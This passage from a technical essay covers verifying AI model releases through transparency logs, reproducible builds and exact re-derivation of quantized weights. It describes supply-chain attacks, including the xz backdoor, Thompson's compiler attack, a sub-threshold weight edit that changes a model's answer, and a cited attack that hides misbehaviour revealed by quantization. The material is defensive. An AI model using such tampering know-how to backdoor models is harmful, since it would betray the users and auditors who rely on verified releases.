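| Go checksum database | Name and version of a code package, with digests of its contents | The `go` command, automatically, and outside auditors | The download fails |
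| Google's Pixel and Android logs | Digest and version of a phone's operating system or app | Owners who run a tool by hand, and outside parties | The phone accepts it if the signature is valid |
| Sigstore's Rekor | Digest of a file, its signature, and the signer's certificate or key | Sigstore's programs, and publishers watching for misuse of their identity | Verification fails, for those who verify |

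Go's log is the strictest. Go programs rely on packages of other people's code, called modules, and the log is meant to ensure that everyone who downloads a given version gets the same one. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) considers two simpler designs. A single server could sign each module, but an attacker who took over that server could sign a malicious copy for one victim and leave no trace. Three or five servers could vote, but this costs more and still wouldn't reveal an attack by someone who controlled a majority. With a log, the attacker has to either put the bad module in the public log, where an auditor can find it, or maintain a split view, in which the victim keeps seeing a different log from everyone else.

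The log doesn't depend on authors' cooperation. When a programmer requests a version that isn't in the log, the server fetches the module and adds an entry. The `go` command stops if the database has no record of a module, since an attacker could otherwise block access to the log and make every file look acceptable. Users have to list private modules as exceptions. By mid-February 2026 the log had 50,138,204 entries, all of which Source Spotter had downloaded and verified. A proof for a log of that size takes at most 26 digests.

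Even here, the protection depended on the client program being correct. Go (2026) announced fixes in August for two bugs. One let a malicious download server forge up to two of the log's tiles and deliver a module that was not in the public log, because the client did not check every tile against the one above it. An auditor could have read the entire log without detecting the attack, because the attack did not change the log.

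Checking the log is optional for owners of Google's Pixel phones. The Pixel log, which dates from 2023, records each operating system image with a fingerprint that identifies the build and a digest of its contents. An owner can connect the phone to a computer and check that its image is in the log, using the commands in Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*. Hardly any owners need to, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023), because the phone already verifies the signature and hashes when it starts. But that startup check doesn't protect against someone misusing the signing key.

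In 2026 Google extended logging to its production Android apps released after May 1, and to operating system modules that update separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". An internal test build can carry a genuine signature even if nobody meant to release it, and so can an AI company's training checkpoints if its systems sign them automatically. The announcement adds that any attempt to deploy a one-off version will be detectable, but this is true only if the person who receives that version checks it or gives it to somebody who does. A phone that refused unlogged software would give much better protection to people who have never heard of the log.

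Anyone can add an entry for any kind of file to Rekor, Sigstore's log, so an entry is not an endorsement. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) recommends that maintainers watch the log for misuse of their identity.

Monitoring a log for releases signed in one's own name has been hard in practice. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that AICR, one of the company's projects, had to read the whole log to find such releases, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Rekor's second version uses tiles, which the project could read about a hundred times faster, so a single process can now keep up. Sigstore nevertheless decided in 2026 to keep the first version as the default, because moving would break existing client programs and the coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures will break them again. A model publisher can choose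 the second version now, as AICR did, and should if it intends to monitor the log for releases signed in its name.

Rekor has had a client bug similar to Go's. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) describes how Cosign, Sigstore's command-line program, could accept a file accompanied by a genuine log entry for something else. An attacker with a stolen identity could use this to sign malware without the owner seeing the signature in the log. A client has to check both that the entry is in the log and that it matches the file being verified.

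### What to put in a model's entry

Blauzvern, a maintainer of Sigstore, recommends designing a log around the claim in each entry and the person who could discover that it is false. For models, a useful claim would be "This is the manifest for version 1.0 of Larch, and there is no other." Anyone who reads the log can then catch a publisher that enters two manifests for one version. An inclusion proof alone wouldn't reveal the second manifest, because both entries would have valid proofs.

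| Field | Example | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The company's release identity | The company can search for entries that it didn't make |
| Name and version | Larch 70B, 1.0 | Readers can spot two manifests for one version |
| Manifest digest and hashing method | SHA-256, with the chunk size | Users can repeat the calculation |
| Type | Weights, quantized copy or service configuration | Readers can tell a new model from a new system prompt |
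| Parent entry | The entry for the original weights | Readers can trace a copy or a hosted service to its source |
| Purpose | Audit, public release or withdrawal | Nobody mistakes a test version for a release |

Google's log entries for its apps contain only a digest, the kind of digest, a package name and a version number. The type, parent and purpose fields are worth adding for models because more parties handle a model than handle a phone app. With parent entries, a user could trace a hosted service back to the weights that an auditor examined, although the entries record only what each party says it used.

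Everything else should stay out of the entry. The publisher can put evaluation results and descriptions in a separate document and list its digest in the manifest. Mistakes in a log are permanent. Google accidentally left a test entry at position 39 of one of its Android logs and now cites it as evidence that entries can't be deleted. A publisher that logs the wrong manifest has to add a withdrawal, and the old inclusion proof will still verify afterward. User software therefore needs to check periodically for withdrawals as well as verify the proof that came with the file.

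### When to log it

The publisher should log a model before any user can load it, so proof of the log entry can accompany the file. Rekor's second version returns this inclusion proof within a few seconds, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* advises storing it with the file and its signature. Users can then verify the model without contacting the log, so the log's operator doesn't learn who is using which model.

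The version sent to an outside evaluator should have its own entry, made before the evaluation starts. If the released Larch has a different manifest, anyone can see this from the log, and the company can't later claim that the evaluator tested something else.

A waiting period, perhaps a day, between logging new weights and serving them could also help. A thief who stole the company's identity could use it to log a malicious version of Larch. If user software accepted only entries at least a day old, the company would have a day to notice and withdraw that version. The wait would reveal launches slightly early, which companies will dislike, and it would harmfully delay urgent repairs to a safety filter. It makes more sense for weights, which change rarely, than for prompts and filters. It also achieves nothing if nobody is watching the log. Unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address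 that Cloudflare uses, sat in public logs for months before anyone reported them.

### Who should run the log

The simplest alternative to a log is a web page listing the digest of each release. This is better than nothing, but the company can later edit the page or show the auditor a different digest from the one everyone else sees. A customer who saved a copy of the page would have trouble proving that it was genuine. A log's operator, however, signs every checkpoint, and each checkpoint commits the operator to the log's entire history up to that point. If the operator later rewrites that history, a customer with an old checkpoint can prove it.

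A log that the publisher runs alone loses much of this advantage. The publisher holds the signing key and can keep up a split view for as long as nobody compares checkpoints. It could also take the log offline after an embarrassing discovery and start a new one. Google's app log is close to this case. Google runs it and invites outsiders to monitor it, but still lists joining a public witness network as a plan.

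Witnesses would fix the split view, but a publisher could still log a digest while withholding the entry behind it, because a witness can verify a consistency proof without seeing the new entries. Outside parties should keep full copies of the log and treat any entry they can't download as a warning sign.

For most publishers, using an existing log with an independent operator is better than running their own, because even a small error can disqualify a log. Cloudflare notes that certificate logs have been disqualified over a single flipped bit, caused by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. A second log with a different operator is a useful backup, and Debian developers wanted more than one log for the same reason, according to 2025 meeting notes on the Debian Wiki. Model releases need a backup less than websites do, since an outage would delay new releases but would not affect files that already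 have their proofs.

A reasonable target seems to be seven witnesses, with signatures required from five. The check would then fail only if at least three cheated, and it would still work with two offline. No two witnesses should belong to the same organization, and neither the publisher nor the log's operator should run one. If there aren't yet enough dependable, independent witnesses, a publisher could start by requiring two signatures out of three and raise the requirement later. That is better than starting with no witnesses, which would leave users relying entirely on the log's operator.

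### What the client does without a proof

The program that loads the model should refuse to run it if the proof is missing or wrong. A warning is much weaker, because an attacker can leave out the proof and hope the user clicks past the warning. Certificate Transparency and Go's log both work mainly because software enforces them by default. Google's logs lack this enforcement, so they protect only the few people who check them.

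Refusing every unlogged model causes problems. Many people run models that they fine-tuned themselves and have no reason to log, though they could list these as exceptions, as Go's users do for private modules. Very few existing models have a signature, let alone a log entry, so a program that started refusing all unlogged models tomorrow would lose its users. It could begin by refusing them only from publishers that have promised to log everything, and warn about the rest. The program must already hold a list of these publishers, since an attacker could remove a promise included in the download.

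The designers also have to decide what the client does when its information is out of date. Chrome stops enforcing Certificate Transparency if it can't update its list of accepted logs for 70 days, because it would otherwise start rejecting valid certificates from newer logs. An attacker who could block updates for that long would avoid the check. A model loader has less need for such a rule, because its user can usually keep running the version that passed the last check, and a company that serves a model to millions of people can be expected to update its software.

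People who use Larch through a chatbot never load the model file, so their software can't refuse to load it. The software could instead refuse to send the question, as Apple's devices do when a server in Apple's private AI cloud can't prove that its software is in a public log.

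## Make the serving software rebuildable from source

A log entry for Larch's inference engine lets everyone confirm that they have the same program, but it doesn't show that the program matches its published source code. A compiler turns source code into machine code, which is very hard to read. Someone who finds nothing wrong in the engine's source has learned little about the file on the server unless they can confirm that the file was built from that source. If the build is reproducible, they can compile the source themselves and check that the result is identical to the file on the server.

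### How to make a build repeatable

Ordinary builds often give different bytes each time. Fixing this takes five steps:

1. Pin the inputs by naming the exact version of the source and the digest of every dependency, including the compiler.
2. Remove accidental differences, such as timestamps and folder names.
3. Record everything else about the build environment that could affect the output.
4. Have other people repeat the build on their own machines.
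5. Compare the digests, and investigate any mismatch.

Without pinned inputs, a build can change even when nobody has touched the code. vLLM (2026), which develops a popular open-source inference engine, describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, although no code change looked related. The build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, released between the two runs. The project now locks the dependencies of its automated test system.

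Timestamps are the most common accidental difference between builds. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) lists "timestamps" six times before any other cause. Many build tools now read the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH and write that date into their output instead of the current time. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that compilers also write folder names into programs, so a build in Alice's home folder differs from one in Bob's. File order varies too, because different disk formats list the same folder's files in different orders and archive programs keep whatever order they receive. The test tool disorderfs shuffles the files on purpose to expose this problem.

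### Debian's record

Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, has worked on reproducible builds for more than ten years. When one of its machines builds a package, it writes a .buildinfo file, which lists the exact versions of the installed software. A rebuilder uses this file to recreate the environment, builds the package again, and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. If they differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both and shows the differences.

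Levsen gave these figures in May 2026:

| Part of Debian | Share reproduced | Failing source packages |
|---|---|---|
| Next release (forky), for ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers | 97.2% | 512 |
| Next release, packages that work on any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Current release (trixie), for ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers | 95.6% | 803 |
| Current release, packages that work on any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
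| Security updates to the current release, for ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers | 82.7% | 15 |

Debian also runs a stress test that builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. The Reproducible Builds status page for the next release shows 95.4% of packages passing, 3.3% producing different bytes, and 0.9% failing to build. The test helps developers find hidden problems, but the figures in the table are more relevant to somebody checking a server because they concern the files that people actually install.

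In May 2026 Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that new packages can't enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, unless a rebuilder can reproduce them. Packages already in testing can't be updated to a version that is no longer reproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited maintainers who can't fix a package to request an exception. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, but Levsen suggested a target of zero such packages for the release after forky.

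These percentages mean little to a user who doesn't trust the rebuilder. Levsen, who helps run Debian's, asked the audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him, and counted only five or six rebuilders for Debian. In June 2026 Reproducible Builds described a demonstration in which the computer requests signed statements from two independent rebuilders that they reproduced a package before installing it. The installation fails if the package or any of its dependencies lacks enough confirmations. A rule this strict would block some software on most desktops, but it may already be practical for a small server. Reproducible Builds also reported that the basic container for Debian's development version had become 100% reproducible.

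Software can also become harder to reproduce over time. In a study that Reproducible Builds summarized in July 2026, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% of the total could still be reproduced. Missing dependencies were the main cause of failed builds. A company that wants auditors to be able to rebuild Larch's engine in five years should therefore archive every dependency, not just a list of download links.

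### What a rebuild catches, and the xz backdoor

Rebuilding works best against someone who tampers with the build machine. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) mentions an attack on ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package. The attackers hijacked its automated build process and added a cryptocurrency miner to the published files. An independent rebuild from the clean source would have produced files that didn't match the published ones.

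A rebuild can't help if the source is malicious. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why remote logins on a Debian test system were about half a second slower than usual. He found a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project. They hid malicious code inside files that looked like test data, and added a build script that extracted the code and inserted it into the library. On some systems the login program loaded this library, so the attacker could have run commands remotely.

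Anyone who rebuilt xz from the official release archive would have run the same script and got the same backdoored library. The project's public code repository contained the disguised test files but not the script that activated them, so comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed the script. However, release archives often contain harmless extra files, which make a malicious one easier to miss.

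Researchers have started to automate this comparison. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool by Li and colleagues that matches released Python source archives to the repository versions they came from. The usual method, matching by version labels, worked for 85% of 2,984 packages. Checking the rest by hand would have meant searching more than 10 million repository changes, and the tool reduced this to under 65,000. But if Jia Tan had also put the script in the repository, this comparison would not have revealed it, and somebody would have had to notice the malicious code by reading it.

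### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's reply

The compiler can also be malicious. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes how an attacker could change a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker also makes the compiler insert all of this malicious code whenever it compiles its own source. They can then delete the malicious code from the source. Everyone who compiles the clean source with the existing compiler gets another malicious compiler, and if they all use that compiler, their rebuilds will match.

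David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler from a different origin. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code, and $T$ the second compiler, and write $X(s)$ for the program that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. The checker first confirms that $A$ reproduces itself, so that $A(s) = A$. They then compile the source twice:

$$C_1 = T(s), \qquad C_2 = C_1(s)$$

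$C_1$ contains different bytes from $A$ because $T$ generates machine code in its own way. But if $A$ has no hidden trick, $C_1$ and $A$ behave alike, since both implement $s$. They should therefore produce identical output when they compile the same source, so $C_2$ should equal $A$ byte for byte. If $A$ does have a hidden trick, $C_2$ won't contain it and the comparison will fail. $T$ doesn't have to be fully trustworthy, but it must not contain the same trick.

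Wheeler's 2009 dissertation applied the method to GCC, the main open-source C compiler, using Intel's compiler as $T$. The method requires the suspect compiler's source and a repeatable build, so outsiders can't use it on NVIDIA's closed GPU compiler.

### An inference server, layer by layer

The company hosting Larch runs a stack of software from many different suppliers. The layers near the top and bottom of this stack are in very different condition:

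| Layer | Has anyone rebuilt it bit for bit? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Yes, for most packages | The last few percent |
| Container | Yes, for some images | Unpinned software, logs and caches |
| Python packages | A minority of those without compiled code | Poor records of the original build |
| Inference engine | Only in part | Compiled GPU code |
| GPU kernels (small programs that do the arithmetic) | No clear public example for NVIDIA chips | Closed compilers, and compilation on the server |
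| Vendor libraries and drivers | Mostly not | No source code |
| Firmware | A few open projects | No source code for most chips |

The weights need separate treatment, because Liu and Tsai found that a different build environment can change the stored numbers themselves.

The operating system is the easiest layer to rebuild, and Debian isn't the only option. In July 2025, the Reproducible Builds project reported that only 9 of the 3,319 source packages in SUSE's next server system still had significant reproducibility problems, and another 7 had fixes on the way.

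A container bundles a program with the other software it needs, and most containers are not reproducible. For *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub projects and could build containers for 1,123 of them. Only 30 gave identical results when built twice. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 reproducible, but the remaining 884 still differed, often because of leftover logs and caches. Solarin rebuilt each container on the same system, so the share that someone else could reproduce on a different system is probably lower. The fixes are often small. In one example, the build instructions installed the newest version of a web library, and the two builds differed. They matched after Solarin pinned the library version and the underlying image, and fixed the date.

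The program that assembles the container also has to be the same. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) describes how developers of Dangerzone, a tool for opening suspicious documents safely, rebuilt an image with Podman instead of Docker and got a different digest. Most of the differences were in the order of files. Builds on different organizations' platforms can still produce the same digest. The June report from Reproducible Builds describes DevGuard, a security project that builds its containers on both GitHub and a German government platform and checks that the digests match.

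Python packages do worse. Dietrich and White tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages with two automated tools, which succeeded for 68.0% and 56.5% of them. Of the rebuilt packages, only 15.4% and 19.1% were byte-for-byte identical to the published ones. A program that ignores harmless differences accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used the same source, but anyone checking a release this way has to trust the program's rules about which differences are harmless. The study also left out every package with compiled components, because neither tool builds them. These include the packages that do most of the computation in an inference server.

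The most detailed attempt at a reproducible inference engine is by a hobbyist. Techno Tim's *Running the Latest vLLM on the NVIDIA DGX Spark* describes a vLLM container in which every input is pinned. An automated check builds the container twice and fails if certain files differ. The check allows differences in the compiled vLLM package, the part a model's users would most want to verify, because NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, can add varying data to its output. llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, has had reproducibility problems too, and Lamb (2025) reports submitting a patch for one of them in *Free software activities in September 2025*. Even a perfectly reproduced engine can give different replies to the same question, for reasons unrelated to the build.

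Some engines use GPU kernels written in Triton, an open-source language whose compiler produces the machine code while the server is running. The container then doesn't hold the final code, so a checker has to pin the compiler and its settings instead. On NVIDIA chips, the last stage of compilation also uses a closed-source program.

The chip's maker largely determines how much of the remaining software anyone can rebuild. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a stack in which vLLM, PyTorch and Triton are open source, but NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit and matrix library are proprietary. AMD's equivalent of CUDA, ROCm, is open, so outsiders could at least try to rebuild it. NVIDIA opened part of its Linux driver in 2022, but the rest of the driver and the firmware on the chip are still closed. In *Numbat*, Tran and Dang (2026) describe a machine-learning system that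 can run on a GPU with no vendor software except the display driver. That removes several closed layers, but the driver still translates the code for the chip.

A malicious version of the firmware or the processor's microcode could undermine all the software that runs above it. Some open firmware projects, such as coreboot, take part in the Reproducible Builds effort. For most server chips, outsiders have only the vendor's signature to rely on.

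### When nobody can rebuild it

The cheapest fallback is a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which system built a file and from which inputs. SLSA, a framework from OpenSSF, grades these statements by how hard they are to forge:

| Build level | Requirement | What a forger has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher supplies a statement | Write a false one |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs it | Interfere with the service, which may be easy |
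| 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from them | Find a serious flaw in the service, or control it |

Level 3 protects well against a single dishonest developer but much less against a company that runs its own build service, since the company could make the service sign a false statement. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that included reproducible builds where possible, but version 1.0 dropped it in 2023. A rebuild by a second organization is stronger evidence that nobody tampered with the build, though provenance is still useful because it records which compiler and inputs the original build used. Muto and Suzaki, whose work also appears in the June report, point out that people can reproduce a compromised build without noticing.

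The published binary is a better fallback for NVIDIA's libraries. Anyone can download the same file, record its digest and look for suspicious behavior, as researchers can with the server images Apple publishes for its private AI cloud. Examining machine code is slow, and a careful attacker could hide a backdoor from most reviewers. But the vendor can't easily give one customer a different version if everyone else has the digest of the normal one.

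A company that keeps its code secret can let an auditor rebuild the software under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor should use their own machine and a compiler that didn't come from the company, then publish the digest of the result. Outsiders have to trust the auditor, and each release needs a new audit, even though serving software may be released weekly.

Secure hardware could make this easier. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth et al., 2025) runs the compiler inside a protected environment that signs a statement linking the digest of the source to the digest of the finished program. The prototype took 42 seconds to start and made builds take 14% longer, and it built complex projects without changes to their code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) adds a second protected program that examines the secret source and signs the findings. Outsiders can then learn that a program came from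 source that passed certain tests, without seeing the source or the program. The tests are automated and will miss some problems, and a company could run many tests and publish only the favorable results. Imamura therefore recommends that the people relying on the results choose the tests. A malicious compiler inside the protected environment would also defeat the scheme, and the chip's maker must be trustworthy.

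For Larch, the hosting company should probably make the operating system, container and open parts of the engine reproducible, log the digests of NVIDIA's binaries, and reserve confidential audits for code it needs to keep secret. It can produce provenance for everything, since doing so takes little work.

### How to judge a claim that a stack is reproducible

Hosts of AI models already advertise openness of this kind, and it is often partial. Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* says that the company has published its server code but is still working on reproducible builds. Until those are ready, outsiders can read the code but can't confirm that the servers run it. Someone assessing such a claim could proceed as follows:

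1. List the layers that the claim covers. Red Hat (2026) reproduced the assembly of its container images from existing packages, and was careful to say that it had not rebuilt the packages themselves.
2. Check that there is a fixed program to compare. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined a private AI service whose gateway compiled its code each time it started.
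3. Get the source, dependencies and build instructions, and compare any release archive with the public repository.
4. Find out what the builders compared. Matching lists of version numbers are much weaker evidence than matching digests of the finished files. If a program ignored some differences, read its rules.
5. Find out who did the rebuilding. Two builds by the publisher on one machine show that the process is stable, but a dishonest publisher could get the same result.
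6. Repeat the build on a clean machine, and use diffoscope on anything that doesn't match. A different timestamp is probably harmless. Different machine code needs an explanation.
7. For each layer that nobody can rebuild, write down the fallback and whom it requires users to trust.
8. Compare the rebuilt digests with the logged manifest for the version now in service, since a successful rebuild of last month's engine says nothing about today's.

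## Re-derive the weights from their stated inputs

Even a reproducible engine will run whatever weights somebody gives it. To check the weights, an outsider can try re-derivation, which means recomputing a model file from its stated inputs and comparing the bytes. To make the four-bit copy of Larch, somebody trains the model, converts the weights to another file format, measures on sample text which weights matter most, and quantizes them. Format conversion is the easiest step to repeat, followed by quantization and the measurement, and training is by far the hardest.

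### Format conversion

Model companies often release weights in a format called safetensors, while llama.cpp and the many programs built on it need GGUF files. The conversion program copies each number into the new layout, rounding if necessary, so two machines are unlikely to produce different results. Liu and Tsai converted the original weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and twice got a file identical to the full-precision GGUF file that another publisher had released. A newer version of the conversion program produced the same weights but different metadata, so a checker needs either the original version or a way to compare the weights separately. They tested only one repository.

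### What publishers record about quantization

Quantization is a build step, like compiling a program, because it turns one file into another that people run. IBM handles it this way in its *gguf* repository, where an automated pipeline converts and quantizes the company's Granite models.

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferring the popular four-bit type Q4_K_M, and checked whether an outsider could obtain four things:

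- the full-precision weights
- the name and version of the quantization program
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one
- the build environment, such as the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings

None of the 198 repositories provided all four. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148, counting cases where the weights come from the declared base model, which may be only the parent of a fine-tuned one. If the repository itself has to include the full-precision file, the number drops to 111.

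None of the files recorded the build environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. They found the llama.cpp release in 19 cards, but found no compiler, processor type or floating-point setting for the quantization in any of them.

The zero measures disclosure, so it doesn't mean the files are impossible to re-derive. A checker can guess the environment, and a matching digest confirms the guess. Liu and Tsai re-derived three of the 198 files this way and didn't test most of the others. But if the digests differ, a checker without a record of the environment can't tell whether the publisher altered the file or used another compiler.

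### From 140 matching tensors to 335

One of the successes was a Q4_K_M copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B by a publisher called bartowski, who discloses more than most. The model card gives the llama.cpp release, and the repository includes the full-precision weights and the calibration file. The copy contains 335 tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model. Liu and Tsai repeated the quantization on an arm64 processor, the type in Apple's recent computers, and counted the tensors that matched bit for bit:

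| Information used | Default build | Build with fused arithmetic off |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 140 | 260 |
| Model card and per-tensor recipe | 193 | 335 |

A checker needs the recipe because "Q4_K_M" is only the name of a preset, which gives most tensors about four bits per weight and some tensors more. bartowski departed from the standard preset by keeping some tensors at 32 bits and giving others five, six or eight. The card doesn't list these choices, but a checker can copy them from the header of the published file.

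On a machine with an x86 processor, the type made by Intel and AMD, Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of this model's 23 quantized versions from the card alone, but they could reproduce all of them with the recipes. For the same publisher's copy of IBM's granite-4.2-3b, they reproduced 263 of 363 tensors without the recipe and all of them with it.

Fused arithmetic concerns calculations that multiply two numbers and add a third. A processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both in one fused operation and round once. With three significant digits, the two methods can give noticeably different answers:

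$$
1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60 =
\begin{cases}
5.61 - 5.60 = 0.01 & \text{(rounding twice)}\\
5.6088 - 5.60 = 0.0088 & \text{(rounding once)}
\end{cases}
$$

The compiler determines the method. On arm64, the compiler that Liu and Tsai used fuses the operations by default. Their default x86 build didn't fuse them, because it targeted a basic version of the processor that lacks the fused instruction.

Real computers keep many more digits, so the differences are tiny, but quantization can amplify them. For each block of weights, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. If two scales are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program picks for the whole block. For example, at a scale of 0.0200, the program stores a weight of 0.131 as the code 7, which the engine reads back as 0.140. At a scale of 0.0202, it stores the same weight as 6, which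 the engine reads back as 0.121.

Turning off fused arithmetic when compiling the quantization code removes this source of disagreement. Liu and Tsai tested four quantization types on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With default builds, three of the four gave different results on arm64 and x86, but all four matched with fused arithmetic off. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one model and one collection of text, but there is no obvious reason to expect a much larger effect on quality elsewhere.

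A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp appeared in July 2026 and was still open in September. Its author also maintains ggufpacker, a tool that packages the inputs to a quantization and publishes evidence that different machines produced the same bytes. For copies made without the fix, ggufpacker can exactly reproduce the simple eight-bit type but not most of the types that search for a scale.

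Liu and Tsai's main trial covered eight files from four Qwen repositories. With the recipe and the compiler setting, seven matched on x86 and five on arm64. In each of two arm64 failures, the only tensor that differed contained blocks of zeros, which the two processor types store as different codes. Both codes read back as zero, so the files behave identically even though their digests differ.

The file that failed on both processors was a four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B made with an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the quantization code to the machine that compiles it. The best of six attempts to re-derive it matched 170 of 339 tensors. For a 1.5B model from the same release, four good-faith rebuilds produced three different results, none of which matched the published file. Many older copies may be impossible to re-derive unless their publishers kept the original program and can say what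 machine it ran on.

### Why the calibration file has to be supplied

Before quantizing, many publishers run the model on sample text to produce an importance matrix, or imatrix, a file that records how much each weight matters. The quantization program uses it to count errors in the more important weights more heavily when choosing a scale.

Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the imatrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B from the same text and the same llama.cpp release. All 186 entries had the right token counts, but none had identical importance values. The typical difference was about 0.0055%. Turning off fused arithmetic didn't help, and the arm64 and x86 results also differed from each other. Each value is a sum over the whole text, and the publisher's machine probably added the terms in an order that Liu and Tsai didn't try.

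That small difference changed 141 of the 335 tensors when they quantized the model with the recomputed imatrix. The publisher therefore has to supply the original file and record its digest. The digest shows which calibration file the publisher used, but a dishonest publisher could still have picked the values in it for its own purposes.

The manifest for Larch's quantized copy should contain the per-tensor recipe, the llama.cpp release, the compiler settings, the processor type, and digests of the full-precision weights and the imatrix. None of the signing and attestation standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the imatrix or enough detail to recreate the build. Whoever makes the copy should sign the manifest. Several independent rebuilders can then repeat the quantization and log whether they got the same file. They don't need a GPU cluster, because llama.cpp quantizes on an ordinary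 processor. Users can read the results without rebuilding anything.

### What approximate comparison misses

If nobody can reproduce the weights exactly, a verifier could accept weights that are close enough. One draft standard for attesting models records an error tolerance for each layer. Liu and Tsai measured what this kind of check would miss.

In a 1.5B model, changing the compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights, typically by 1.4% of the weights' standard deviation. Tampering with a four-bit code moves a weight by at least one quantization step, typically 27% of the standard deviation, so random tampering is detectable once there is enough of it. But a checker who doesn't know the build environment has to tolerate the differences that honest builds could produce across several possible environments. With that tolerance, about two million edits, or just under 0.2% of the four-bit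 weights, could go undetected.

A targeted attack can succeed with much less. Liu and Tsai made small edits, each below the threshold, to the numbers that determine how likely the model is to choose one particular word. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack also worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. Any of these edits would have changed the file's digest.

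Re-deriving a random sample of the file and checking for an exact match can also miss small changes. If an attacker altered 100 of the 27 million blocks in a 7B model, a checker would have to recompute about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Repeating the whole quantization is simpler.

Even an exact match can't rule out that somebody designed the source weights to misbehave after quantization. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) presents such an attack on GGUF, so evaluators should test the quantized copies people run as well as the original.

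### Why a second training run gives different weights

Training starts from random weights. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs with different starting weights end with different but equally valid final weights, so there is no single correct result to compare with. A company can fix this by publishing the starting weights and the exact order of the training data.

Rounding is harder to control. Suppose that a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

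$$(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010$$

In the first sum, each 4 disappears when the computer rounds. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently, so the same program can give slightly different answers. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences accumulate. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine with the same software, so an auditor with different chips will still get different weights.

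In 2024, recording training seemed more practical than repeating it. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, called weights "generally non-reproducible" and demonstrated a system in which a security chip in the server signed a record linking the software, the training data and the resulting weights. The system worked only for fine-tuning, on public data and on Microsoft's cloud, and nobody had audited it. Outsiders also have to trust the hardware to rely on such a record.

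### Replaying a run exactly

Exact replay is now possible for small models. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens in 27.8 days, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on a Mac, an ordinary CPU or a consumer NVIDIA GPU and should get the same bits.

Gensyn's software does every sum in a fixed order on all hardware and avoids fused operations, as in the fix for quantization. It also computes each random number from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on which GPU draws it. The order of the training text is the same however many GPUs take part. An auditor's computer computes the 48 GPUs' shares of a step one after another, combines them in the original order and updates the weights. The auditor then compares the digest of the result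 with the published one. Gensyn had some practice at this comparison during training, because engineering problems interrupted the run several times and it could compare the digests of the steps it repeated.

The main drawback is speed. Gensyn's software was 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one server and 5.2 times slower on six. Computing a digest at every step raised the six-server slowdown to about 6.7 times. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

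Open-1B took roughly 32,000 GPU-hours to train, so a single H100 working at the same rate would need about 3.7 years to audit the whole run. Larch has 43 times as many weights, so training it this way on the same amount of text would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours. A full audit would take about another 1.4 million.

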